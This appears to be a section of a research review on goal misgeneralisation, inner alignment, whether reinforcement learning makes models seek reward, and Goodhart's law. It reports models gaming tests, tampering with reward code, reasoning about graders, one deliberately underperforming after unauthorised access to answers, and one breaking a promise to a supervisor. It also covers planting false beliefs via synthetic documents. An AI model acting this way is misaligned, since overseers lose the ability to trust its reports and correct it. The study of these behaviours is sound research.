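Maier and colleagues predict that some inputs will still trigger misgeneralisation as models and data sets grow. The evidence so far supports their prediction about model size, although larger models often do better on average. D'Amour and colleagues repeated their ImageNet test with 30 copies of a larger network that had first trained on a far bigger collection of photographs. Average accuracy on pixelated pictures rose from 20 to 56 per cent, and the standard deviation between copies fell from 2.4 to 0.8 percentage points. On low-contrast pictures, average accuracy rose from 9 to 46 per cent, but so did the standard deviation, from 0.8 to 1.9 points.

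Baines and colleagues found that a few conflicting examples strongly affected models with 12, 27 and 110 billion weights. In another test, they fine-tuned models on examples that demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. Earlier training on charter documents raised obedience to the other two from 26 to 37 per cent in the 27-billion model, and from 19 to 53 per cent in the 110-billion one. The models come from different families, so the larger gain may not be due to size. When an invented programming language replaced the charter, fine-tuning made models of every size worse at applying the rules that the examples left out. Barzdukas and colleagues also saw accuracy on the untrained label fall to zero in a model with 27 billion weights. They had built this behaviour in, so we can't infer from the result whether larger models develop it less often by themselves.

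More varied data help if they include cases where the intended rule and its rivals lead to different behaviour. CoinRun generates its levels automatically, so the agents had already trained on many arrangements of obstacles without learning to pursue the coin. They learned to pursue it when a few training levels put the coin in other places. Shah and colleagues found something similar in a grid world where an agent collects apples and picks up shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around, and in longer games they kept collecting shields after all the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, some of which continued after the last monster had died, did not keep collecting them.

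Partly varying the training data may not be enough to stop a model from relying on the wrong cue. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the cheese appeared at random within a region around one corner, and the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large. Varied data also take longer to learn from. *Facts in Stats* (2025) trained language models on artificial text and tested whether they could recall facts in unfamiliar sentence patterns. Low diversity could severely damage recall, but the highest diversity helped only with enough training, and an intermediate level worked best when training was short. The network could represent a perfectly generalising solution at every level of diversity, so the failures occurred because training did not find one.

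Regularly adding recent data can leave a gap too. Barzdukas and colleagues labelled questions by year and built a model that could adopt any of three cut-off years, answering questions up to that year and refusing later ones. Training on questions labelled 2025 moved the cut-off to 2025, and further training on those labelled 2026 moved it to 2026. Accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero throughout.

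### Inner alignment

In 2019, before the CoinRun experiment, Hubinger and colleagues described this kind of failure for the special case of a network that itself searches through possible plans. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser and call the standard by which it ranks plans its mesa-objective. In their terms, the training algorithm is the base optimiser, and the measure it improves is the base objective. Developers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever training happens to produce. Inner alignment is the problem of making the two objectives agree. Outer alignment is the problem of making the base objective agree with what the developers want.

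In the red-door example, an agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things score equally in training, where the doors are red. When the doors are blue, an agent that still goes to the door is robustly aligned, meaning that its objective agrees with the base objective in new settings as well as in training. An agent that heads for some other red object is pseudo-aligned, because its objective agreed with the base objective only on the training data.

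The CoinRun agent behaves like a pseudo-aligned one, but Langosco and colleagues say their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimisation. A network could run to the end of the level, jumping whenever it meets a gap, without comparing plans or representing any goal. The CoinRun tests reveal only what Hubinger and colleagues call the "behavioural objective", which is the objective that a system's behaviour appears to optimise. Finding a mesa-objective would take evidence about the network's internal workings. Shah and colleagues avoid this issue by defining goal misgeneralisation purely in terms of behaviour and abilities.

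Maier and colleagues cite Hubinger and colleagues for the broader use of "inner misalignment", which covers any difference from the Bayes optimum and doesn't require a learned objective. Confusing this with the narrower meaning, which does require one, can lead readers to rank models in the wrong order. Suppose 1 per cent of the training mazes have blue doors, and reaching a door earns a reward of 1. A door-seeking agent that gets lost in 5 per cent of all mazes has an excess loss of 0.05. A red-seeking agent that never gets lost fails only where the door is blue, so its excess loss is 0.01. By the broad definition, the red-seeking agent is less misaligned. But in a building where all the doors are blue, it fails every time, while the door-seeking agent still fails only 5 per cent of the time.

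The agents also need different training. More practice in the same mazes could teach the door-seeking agent to find its way, but it might only make the red-seeking agent faster at reaching red things. The red-seeking agent needs mazes where reaching a red thing does not also mean reaching a door.

The broad definition also makes inner misalignment too easy to prove, because almost every large model has some excess loss and would therefore count as inner misaligned. Positive excess loss is not enough to show that a model has acquired a goal of its own and that the goal is wrong, which is a much stronger claim.

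## Tests of whether trained models pursue their reward

If reinforcement learning gives a model a goal of its own, reward is an obvious candidate. Sutton and Barto's sentence about the agent's "sole objective", read literally, describes a model with that goal, and the OSA amounts to the same claim on the aim reading. A model that valued reward for its own sake could be dangerous even with a flawless reward function, because it would have a motive to deceive or take over whatever provides the reward. People argued for years about whether training produces such models before anyone had a good way to test it. The most direct test so far is in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a joint project of OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research.

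### Reward as reinforcement

In a 2022 essay, Alex Turner argued that trained agents will not, in general, optimise for reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it earns a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. His argument is mainly about policy gradient methods.

In the update rule for the robot that turns left or right to look for cans, the reward multiplies the step. It affects how far the weights move, but the robot's network never receives it as an input. If a developer presses a reward button whenever a robot drops rubbish into a bin, each press strengthens the computations that led to this success. Those computations were about rubbish and bins, such as recognising a crisp packet and reaching for it. Turner thinks training is unlikely to build computations about the button unless such computations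 were already helping to choose the robot's actions.

Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for reward itself. It therefore need not produce agents that want reward, though people often object that it must. If a robot earns reward exactly when rubbish lands in a bin, a robot that wants rubbish in bins does as well as one that wants reward. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes, yet most people care about food, friends and children rather than the number of copies of their DNA. Turner also rejects the appeal to convergence theorems such as the one for Q-learning, because they require an agent to keep trying every action, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself.

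Finally, a robot that understands its own training might deliberately leave the button alone. If it wants rubbish in bins, it might foresee that pressing the button would train it to keep pressing it, and that less rubbish would then end up in bins. Turner thinks people avoid addictive drugs for much the same reason. This argument assumes that the robot wanted rubbish in bins before it had any goal about reward, so it can't explain why the goals should form in that order.

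### Replies to Turner

The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that a simple training algorithm can produce a network that runs a more sophisticated algorithm of its own. For example, a network with no inputs that chooses between two levers, of which only the left gives a high reward, learns to pull the left one. If the rewards then swap, it keeps pulling left until a lot of further training changes its weights. This network fits Turner's description. But the same algorithm can also train a network with a memory, which receives the history of its choices and rewards, while the rewards swap from time to time. After training, this network switches levers after a few low rewards, even with its weights frozen.

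The best possible strategy here is to calculate which lever is more likely to give a reward. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80 per cent of the time and the bad one 20 per cent, and the history so far implies a 1 per cent chance that they have swapped. A pull without a reward is four times as likely if they have swapped, so each failure multiplies the odds of a swap by four. The odds start at 1 to 99. They reach 64 to 99 after three failures in a row and 256 to 99 after four, so the network should change levers after the fourth. Training favours networks that approximate this calculation, although the training algorithm has no model of the levers.

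Gwern's example shows that a policy gradient method can produce a reward-maximising policy. The example depends on the network receiving its rewards as inputs and on payoffs that keep changing, so it doesn't show that such policies are common. Collecting the payoff is the task in this game, so the network doesn't have to choose reward over finishing the task.

Other critics questioned the claim that training selects equally for reward and for what accompanies it. This holds only if the two always occur together, and real rewards are imperfect. Suppose unit tests (small automatic checks of a program's output) grade a programming model that can properly solve 80 per cent of its tasks. On another 5 per cent, it could pass by returning the exact outputs that the tests check for. A model that aims to do the tasks would get an average reward of 0.80, and one that aims to pass the tests would get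 0.85, which is a reason to expect gradient descent to favour the second. Turner answered that a difference in loss is a reason to expect an outcome but does not describe the steps by which training would reach it. A model with a narrow habit of faking outputs when it gets stuck would also average 0.85, without having a general aim of satisfying its grader.

Turner's critics disagree with his essay less than it seems. A co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization* replied that the paper had already made the essay's basic point. Several critics accepted that reward does not become an agent's goal by definition, but disagreed with Turner about how likely it is to become one in practice.

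### Gaming a specification and valuing reward

By 2025, language models were often passing tests by cheating, and people asked Turner whether this had proved him wrong. He answered in a second essay that "reward hacking" covers two behaviours. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well, for instance by hard-coding the answers to unit tests. In reward optimisation, it tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the function that computes it. Turner's 2022 claim was about reward optimisation, and he considers the cheating seen in language models to be basically pure specification gaming.

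The boundary between specification gaming and reward tampering is not always clear. One commenter recalled a model that was told to make a program run fast and overwrote the timer so that it showed zero. This is specification gaming if the timer only supplies information to the reward function, and tampering if the timer is part of that function.

A model's written reasoning is also inconclusive evidence of whether it pursues reward. If a chain of thought includes "to get higher reward, I should do X", the model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or imitating texts about AI. It may also be pursuing reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake.

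Turner has withdrawn one of his arguments. In 2022 he reasoned that an agent knows nothing about reward early in training, so other goals would form first. But language models are trained on text about reward and reinforcement learning before their own reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts about reward can therefore be present from the first step, and training can strengthen them whenever they precede a success. He now also suspects that models learn from their training text that clever AIs crave reward, and then imitate them. He therefore considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022.

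He still predicts that reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a reward optimiser, and he set out what would prove him wrong. Someone would have to publish a result in which a trained system, given a clear choice between more reward and finishing the task, chooses the reward more than 70 per cent of the time across diverse tasks. The behaviour must come from standard reinforcement learning, not from instructions to maximise reward or examples of doing so. The system must also try to influence the reward signal itself, by tampering with it or deceiving the process that assigns it.

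Turner's main evidence is Anthropic's 2024 study of reward tampering, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, starting with flattery, and then let it edit a copy of its own reward function. Turner reports 8 edits in 33,000 trials. Anthropic's summary gives 45 in 32,768, and in 7 of those the model also altered the tests that would have exposed the change. Even the higher figure is about one trial in 700, which supports Turner's view of that model. But the experiment measured only tampering. Turner acknowledges that a model could also choose ordinary actions because they earn reward, and he knew of no reliable way to test for that.

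### Models that reason about their graders

Since then, developers have published much evidence that their models at least reason about how they are graded. In March 2026, OpenAI described metagaming, its term for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. It studied a stage of o3's training in which reinforcement learning was meant only to improve capabilities, before any safety training. The share of transcripts with metagaming rose during this stage in both capability and alignment tests. In the alignment tests, explicit statements that the model was facing an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent.

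Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, because metagaming also increased in a test where the length of the reasoning hardly changed. Incentives did affect how much the model reasoned about being evaluated. In one test, this reasoning increased greatly over training when the model learned that a score above a certain threshold would prevent its deployment, but there was no such increase when a score below the threshold would prevent it.

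Alignment training did not reliably remove metagaming. Between the end of capability training and release, its rate fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent in a test with an impossible programming task, and rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent in the test about deployment. In a third test, where the model can falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent and bad behaviour from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. OpenAI cannot yet tell whether the model now behaves well in that test for good reasons or has stopped writing its metagaming down. In ordinary use, reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.03 per cent of the ChatGPT responses they sampled.

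Anthropic has looked for similar signs in its models' internal activity and published the results in its 2026 system cards, the reports that accompany new models. As Højmark and colleagues summarise them, a monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, including some in which neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Anthropic also found that Claude Fable 5 represents easily exploited environments differently from others, and that this difference grew during training. Claude Mythos Preview, after gaining unauthorised access to a task's correct answers, submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

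Anthropic also tested whether these internal representations affect Fable 5's behaviour. Suppressing them lowered the model's reward in training environments that were easy to exploit. But the changes in behaviour were mostly to superficial habits of style and presentation, and Anthropic saw no serious increase in misbehaviour. It describes most of the awareness as a passive expectation of being graded. A model can expect to be graded without being motivated by the grade, and these measurements mostly detect the expectation.

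### Two copies with opposite beliefs

To test a model's motive, Højmark and colleagues changed what it believes about its grader and observed whether its behaviour changed accordingly. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it has some internal representation of its grader and lets its beliefs about the grader's preferences guide its behaviour. The grader can be the program that assigns reward in training, the scorer of a test or a monitor in deployment. Turner's definition of a reward optimiser does not require an internal representation of reward, but it does require the model to sacrifice the task for reward, which Højmark and colleagues' definition does not.

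The simplest method is to state the grader's preference in the prompt, and this sometimes works. In one case, a user asked for a random odd number, while a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewards even ones. A late o3 checkpoint (a copy of the model saved late in training) answered 4. But capable models often recognise such a set-up as a test, and some then follow the user's request because they infer that the real grader rewards doing so.

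Højmark and colleagues therefore used synthetic document fine-tuning. They trained the model on thousands of invented news articles, memos and academic papers written as though a false claim were true. For example, the documents might describe how OpenAI's automatic grader gives higher marks to programs that build lists with a comprehension, a compact Python expression, instead of a for-loop. The documents never show a model acting on this information, so the trained model cannot copy the behaviour from them.

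Teaching a model only that the grader likes comprehensions gives an ambiguous result, because the model may infer that users like them too and write them to please the users. In early trials, for example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents about a fictional EU law in favour of comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and started to write comprehensions.

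The final method sets the grader against another authority. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on documents in which the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$ and the other authority $D$ prefers the opposite, $\neg f$. They fine-tune a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If $R$ is the share of programs that have the feature, then

$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

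If the first copy writes comprehensions in 70 per cent of its programs and the second in 40 per cent, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. If both copies follow the other authority, the gap is negative. A gap of zero could mean that the model ignores both authorities or gives them equal weight.

The other authorities were the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership, and the fictional EU law, which served as a control. Besides comprehensions, the researchers tested single against double quotation marks, and code that handles errors gracefully against code that stops at once. None of these choices affects whether a program works. The researchers trained each copy on about 9,200 documents, half for each authority, and matched the amount of text almost exactly.

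### Models with known motives

Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on models they had trained to have particular motives, because nobody knows in advance which authority an ordinary model serves. They trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, the users and the leadership. On short Python tasks, every version had a large gap in favour of its own authority. For the version trained to please the grader, the gap against users was 81 points. The method did less well with the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four test environments. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader.

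Redwood Research, a safety organisation, provided a more independent check. It had trained two models on programming tasks with reinforcement learning, and both learned to cheat by editing the unit tests. On short Python tasks that could use either comprehensions or loops, the average gap in favour of the grader's choice rose from 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 for the version that cheats. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, it rose from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had independently judged that gpt-oss-120b had learned a stronger tendency to cheat.

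The documents didn't mention editing unit tests, so the habit of cheating can't explain the increase by itself. Training on one kind of cheating apparently made gpt-oss-120b more responsive to its grader's preferences in general, even on matters as trivial as loops. Turner's distinction remains valid, but specification gaming and responsiveness to the grader's preferences seem to develop together, at least in these two models.

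### The grader gap during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints from the same capabilities-focused training of o3 that OpenAI had examined for metagaming. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three features and two directions. They then measured the style of the programs the copies wrote in 14 test environments.

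The gap, averaged over all 14, rose from the early to the late checkpoints in every pairing that involved the grader, but changed comparatively little in pairings without it, such as users against leadership. This counts against the possibility that later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better, since one would then expect all the gaps to grow. Højmark and colleagues also examined other explanations, such as longer reasoning that gives a model more chances to recall the documents, and found none that adequately accounts for the rise.

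The rise varied between tasks, which the average does not show. It was clear on the short Python tasks and in a test about promises, but smaller on a set of longer programming exercises and on tasks with an ethical dilemma, where for some pairings it was uncertain or slightly negative.

### Promises and falsified logs

Quotation marks have no bearing on safety, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The test is a programming task that requires a certain editing tool. To get the necessary permissions, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will never use that tool, so it can't finish the task without breaking its word. The last two columns compare the results for the two sets of documents:

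| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Grader gap | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 68 |

The ratio of the odds is useful because percentages have little room to change near 0 or 100. For the same reason, Højmark and colleagues average the difference in log-odds (the logarithm of this ratio) across environments. In a second test, where the model faces pressure to falsify a regulatory report, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

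The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time before it read any documents, so the documents about a grader that rewards completion did not make an honest model dishonest. The big change came from the opposite documents, which made the model keep a promise it had usually broken. Encouragingly, this shows that the late model was capable of honesty. But its honesty depended on the grader, and leadership's demand for honesty had little effect when the grader rewarded something else.

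In one transcript, the model recalls that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, but reasons that the grader runs unit tests that an honest answer would fail. It makes the promise and then uses the tool. The researchers picked this example for its clarity, and the model's reasoning is not always so explicit.

### Criticisms of the study

The o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, and one commenter on the study expected such training to make models give more weight to the leadership's wishes. It might well do so, but gpt-oss-120b had safety training before its release and still favoured the grader by an average of 33 points on comprehensions. The same commenter pointed out that a company's leadership is unlikely to have a strict policy on quotation marks, so a model may have good reason to discount such a policy. This could make the grader look more influential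 than it is at any one checkpoint, but it does not easily explain why the gap grew across checkpoints, since they all read the same documents.

The study is also entirely behavioural. It doesn't identify anything inside the network that represents the grader, and it doesn't test whether the model values the grader's approval for itself or wants it in order to avoid modification or gain influence later. Asking the model doesn't help. A researcher who worked with it noted that almost any question about reward makes it speculate at length about what the questioner wants to hear, which leaves room for nearly any interpretation.

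Højmark and colleagues list further limits. All the evidence of a rise comes from one training run of one model family, and most of the tasks were short. They needed many attempts to find a working recipe for the documents, so if another model showed no gap, either the model or the recipe could be responsible. Each result also comes from a single fine-tuned copy, but when they trained five copies of a smaller model on overlapping samples of documents, the final rates stayed between 82 and 86 per cent. This suggests that chance differences between copies are much smaller than the main effects.

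The method may not work for long because it depends on models accepting false documents as true. One of the researchers said in discussion that developers could probably train even current models to notice implanted beliefs, and more capable models might notice without such training. A model that noticed could then behave as it thought the experimenters wanted, which is the problem that led the researchers to stop stating preferences in the prompt.

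### Whether the results refute Turner

Turner's test requires a model to choose between getting reward and finishing the task. In the experiments on programming style, the model doesn't have to make that choice, because a program with for-loops does the job as well as one with comprehensions. The 86-point gap therefore doesn't count towards his 70 per cent threshold.

The honesty experiment comes closer. When the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task done, finishing the task meant giving up reward. The late checkpoint avoided breaking its promise in 91 per cent of trials, well above 70 per cent. But the early checkpoint also kept its promise in 76 per cent of trials, and in 60 per cent when the grader rewarded completion. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets of documents encouraged honesty by discussing it so much. This effect probably accounts for some of the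 91 per cent, and two honesty tests do not meet Turner's request for diverse tasks.

In separate tests whose prompts stated or hinted at the grader's preferences, two o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent of transcripts, which is below Turner's threshold. They reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent. So in at least 7 per cent of transcripts, a model took such an action without writing anything about the grader, and a developer relying on its written reasoning would have missed these cases.

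None of the contrastive experiments tested whether a model would try to influence the reward signal. The late o3 checkpoint deceived a supervisor in the story, but it did so to pass the grader's tests, not to corrupt them. Redwood's models came closest to influencing the signal, since they edited the files that determined their reward. As with the timer, one can ask whether this is tampering or specification gaming, and Redwood's training had rewarded this particular trick. The study thus gives Turner's critics evidence that reinforcement learning can make models care more about what graders want, but it does not meet the conditions he set.

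Some of those critics doubt that it matters much whether a model would tamper with its reward or merely game its tests. A deployed model usually has no reward signal to overwrite, so the two kinds of model may behave alike. Others have replied that the difference affects what developers should do, because protecting the machinery that computes the reward becomes a priority if models value the reward signal itself. Models that keep learning after deployment may also have access to such a signal.

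### Seeking reward and earning it

A model can seek reward and still be bad at getting it. The o3 checkpoint that answered 4 was trying to satisfy a grader it had found in the metadata. If the real grader checked whether the user got an odd number, that answer earned no reward. A reward-seeker may also lack skill, like the chess network that aims for checkmate but loses games. Even conclusive proof that a model pursues reward would therefore not show that it minimises the population objective. The OSA could be true of such a model on the aim reading and false on the score reading.

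A nearly perfect score also does not show what a model is pursuing. Suppose a grader marks mathematics problems correctly, and three models each solve 99 per cent of them. One wants to help its users, another wants the grader's approval, and the third wants to avoid modification and has worked out that it can do so by getting good marks. All three have the same excess loss, which is at most 0.01. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible as reward-seeking itself, and that they carry different risks. The three models would begin to behave differently when nobody was marking their work, or when the third no longer expected its marks to affect whether anyone modified it.

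## Whether a small shortfall can cause large harm

For the mushroom app, an excess loss of 0.01 means one avoidable mistake per hundred photographs. For general-purpose AI systems, Maier and colleagues think that a gap between what the developer wants and what training produces could lead to people losing control of the system. The argument for this requires a flawed objective, very strong training and a system that acts on its own, as well as the failure of the OSA.

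### The argument for a limit on optimisation

Maier and colleagues argue that a model's score differs from its true worth because training doesn't return a minimiser of the population objective, and that objective is only a proxy for what the developer wants. They then appeal to Goodhart's law, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern put as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, an agent rewarded for checkpoints learned to circle endlessly collecting them and never finished the race. Training may at first improve both the score and performance on the real goal, and then, past some breaking point, raise the score at the expense of the real goal. A developer would need a formula for the real goal to calculate the breaking point in advance, but developers use a proxy because they lack that formula.

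The last part of the argument concerns agents. Staying switched on, gathering resources and becoming more capable are useful for almost any goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Strong training may therefore favour models that do these things and resist interference. Maier and colleagues argue that developers can't reliably train this behaviour away, because they can't specify it precisely and a trained model might not satisfy the specification anyway. Once a system could defeat attempts to correct it, the loss of control would be irreversible. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation, which could be imposed by stopping training early or using a smaller model.

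*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that evidence for one step of such a chain doesn't automatically support the rest. An AI system that exploits a badly written objective has failed, but it takes further argument to show that the failure would spread, that nobody could stop it and that recovery would be impossible.

### Goodhart's law and the tails of the errors

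The mathematical support for the Goodhart step comes mainly from El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They write the measure as

$$M = G + \xi$$

where $G$ is the true goal value of a candidate, such as a trained model, and $\xi$ is the error in its score. They then keep only the candidates in the top share $\alpha$ by score, and work out what happens to $G$ as $\alpha$ shrinks. In most of their theorems, the error is independent of the goal.

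The result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Suppose goal values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. To reach a score of $m$, a perfect candidate needs an error of $m-1$ and a worthless one needs an error of $m$. If the errors follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.01, the larger error is rarer by the same enormous factor at every score, so the perfect candidate keeps its advantage and the average goal value of the selected candidates levels off at 0.99.

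Now let the errors follow a power law, whose density falls as $x^{-3.5}$. At a score of 2, the worthless candidate needs an error twice as large, which is 11 times as rare. At a score of 101, it needs an error only 1 per cent larger, which is about 3.5 per cent rarer. A huge score is then almost entirely luck. If the smallest possible error is 0.01, stricter selection has this effect:

| Candidates selected | Lowest score selected | Average goal value |
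|---|---|---|
| All | – | 0.50 |
| 1 in 150 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| 1 in 230,000 | 2 | 0.64 |
| 1 in 36 million | 11 | 0.52 |

A distribution with many extreme values, like the power law, has a heavy tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak if the correlation between score and goal among the top candidates falls to zero, and strong if it becomes negative. Where the correlation stays positive and optimisation remains useful, the law is benign. They proved results for these cases:

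| Distribution of the goal | Distribution of the error | Result as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Exponential | The correlation reaches zero and the goal value levels off |
| Normal | Normal | The correlation falls very slowly to zero |
| Uniform | Power law | The correlation turns negative, and the goal value falls back to its overall average |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail | The correlation approaches 1 |
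| Power law | Power law with a much heavier tail | The correlation turns negative |
| Exponential, with no lower limit | Heavier-tailed for worse candidates | The average goal value falls without limit |

Maier and colleagues describe the weak regime as one in which optimisation becomes useless. That fits the exponential case but not the normal one. If the errors are normal with half the standard deviation of the goal, a candidate scoring 5 has an expected goal value of 4, and one scoring 10 has an expected goal value of 8. The correlation falls only because the top candidates' scores lie so close together.

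They also say that avoiding the strong regime requires errors with a lighter tail than the goal's, but this condition is stricter than necessary. For two power laws, the published theorem gives a negative correlation whenever the errors have the heavier tail, but the constant in its formula has the required sign only if the exponents differ by more than 1. If the goal's density falls as $g^{-4}$ and the errors' as $x^{-3.5}$, the average goal value still grows without limit, even though the errors have the heavier tail.

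Even in the strong regime, selecting by score never does worse on average than picking at random, as long as errors are independent of the goal. A better candidate needs less luck to reach any given score, so it is at least as likely to be selected. The harm in the table above is that extreme selection loses nearly everything moderate selection gained, but the goal doesn't fall below 0.5.

Disaster requires errors that depend on the goal, as in the last case El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved. In that case, errors have the same mean and variance for candidates of every quality, but the worse a candidate is, the heavier the tail of its errors. The very highest scores then belong mostly to terrible candidates. The theorem shows that such cases are possible, but not how often they occur.

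Dependence between the goal and the error is hard to avoid for trained models. The score $\exp(-\mathcal{L})$ that Maier and colleagues use cannot exceed 1 when the loss cannot be negative, as with the zero–one loss and the cross-entropy of a classifier, so an error of 10 is possible only for a model whose true value is −9 or lower. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that the outcome in this situation may depend on whether the goal's tail is heavier for very bad values or for very good ones, but they call their discussion speculative because their theorems don't cover it. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption of independence. They found that dependence doesn't change the kind of effect when goal and error both have light tails, and gave an example of over-optimisation with a light-tailed goal and heavy-tailed errors.

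Nobody has measured these tails for a general-purpose AI system. Maier and colleagues consider the strong regime a plausible default because a proxy leaves many aspects of behaviour unconstrained, and the error can grow along any of them. Their argument is a reason for concern, but it doesn't establish the shape of the tails. The theorems also treat optimisation as picking the highest-scoring candidate from a fixed pool, whereas gradient descent moves through the space of models step by step and may never come near those with the most misleading scores.

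### Uniform and average error

A simpler calculation avoids assumptions about tails. Suppose the score of every possible policy is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, and training returns a policy $\hat\pi$ whose score is within $\delta$ of the highest. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the highest true value. Then

$$G(\hat\pi) \ge M(\hat\pi) - \varepsilon \ge M(\pi^*) - \delta - \varepsilon \ge G(\pi^*) - \delta - 2\varepsilon$$

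The first and last steps hold because every score is accurate to within $\varepsilon$. The middle step holds because no policy, including $\pi^*$, scores more than $\delta$ above $\hat\pi$. The developer therefore loses at most $2\varepsilon + \delta$. If scores are accurate to within 0.02 and the training shortfall is 0.05, the loss is at most 0.09.

Under this condition, Goodhart's law can't cause serious harm. Stronger training only reduces $\delta$, and the harm from imperfect training is no larger than the shortfall itself. But the condition must hold for every policy, including strange ones nobody would think to test.

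A small average error gives no such protection. Suppose there are 1,000 policies, and 999 of them have true values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and perfectly accurate scores. The last one is worth −10 but has a score of 2. The average error is 12/1,000, or 0.012. A developer who picks the policy with the highest score gets the worst one. A developer who tries only some of the policies, chosen at random, and keeps the best-scoring of those usually misses it:

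| Policies tried | Chance of trying the bad one | Average true value of the policy kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.80 |
| 100 | 10% | −0.11 |
| 1,000 | 100% | −10 |

Another way to limit optimisation is to pick a policy at random from the top tenth by score. This also has a 1 per cent chance of choosing the bad policy, and the average true value of the chosen policy is slightly higher, at 0.84. Jessica Taylor proposed this kind of rule, called a quantiliser, in 2016.

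The average error does limit the worst error if every policy makes up at least a share $p$ of the test. No single error can then exceed the average divided by $p$. In the example, this limit is 0.012/0.001 = 12, which is exactly the error on the bad policy. To guarantee that no error exceeds 0.1, the developer would need an average error of at most 0.0001.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves results of this kind for reward models, such as the network that predicts people's ratings when developers train a chatbot. A low enough average error on the test data guarantees a nearly optimal policy. But for any fixed level of error, there are data distributions on which a reward model has that error but still leads to a very bad policy, because the policy can learn to take actions that the data hardly ever contain. Similar problems remain when developers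 penalise the policy for drifting from its starting point.

A proxy can lead to the worst outcome even if it almost always agrees with the goal. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. Sending both trains straight on is worth 0.9, turning one is worth 0.7 or 0.4, depending on which, and turning both causes a crash worth 0. If the agent has the same values except that it values the crash at 1, it will crash the trains. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, so an agent could value 99.9999 per cent of them correctly and still choose the worst.

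Cross and colleagues prove that one wrong value is always enough to produce a harmful proxy if people consider no state of the world perfect. In a continuous world, the region of disagreement can be arbitrarily small. A proxy can be harmful even if it includes everything people care about. For example, a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but weighs them differently from its owner, may sacrifice satisfaction completely. All these theorems show only that harmful proxies exist. Cross and colleagues expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict accuracy test to be well aligned, and they don't estimate how likely training is to produce a harmful one.

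Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that harmful proxies are the normal case for a sufficiently capable agent that cares only about outcomes. They calculate how much information about the designer's preferences a safe proxy must contain:

$$\text{bits} \ge \frac{1}{p}\left[a\log_2\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{1-b}\right]$$

Here $a$ is the lowest acceptable value, and $b$ is roughly the value the agent would produce by optimising an unrelated objective. $p$ is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. With $a = 0.5$, $b = 0.01$ and $p = 10^{-6}$, the bound is 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photo files.

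The bound becomes prohibitive only if particular outcomes are far harder to bring about or safe ones are far rarer. Marklund and colleagues think both are true in realistic settings, where describing a single outcome might take terabytes. But their main theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. They extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share a value, but not to an agent that can generalise from one group to another. Real systems can learn from examples because similar outcomes have similar values.

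### Finding the point at which to stop

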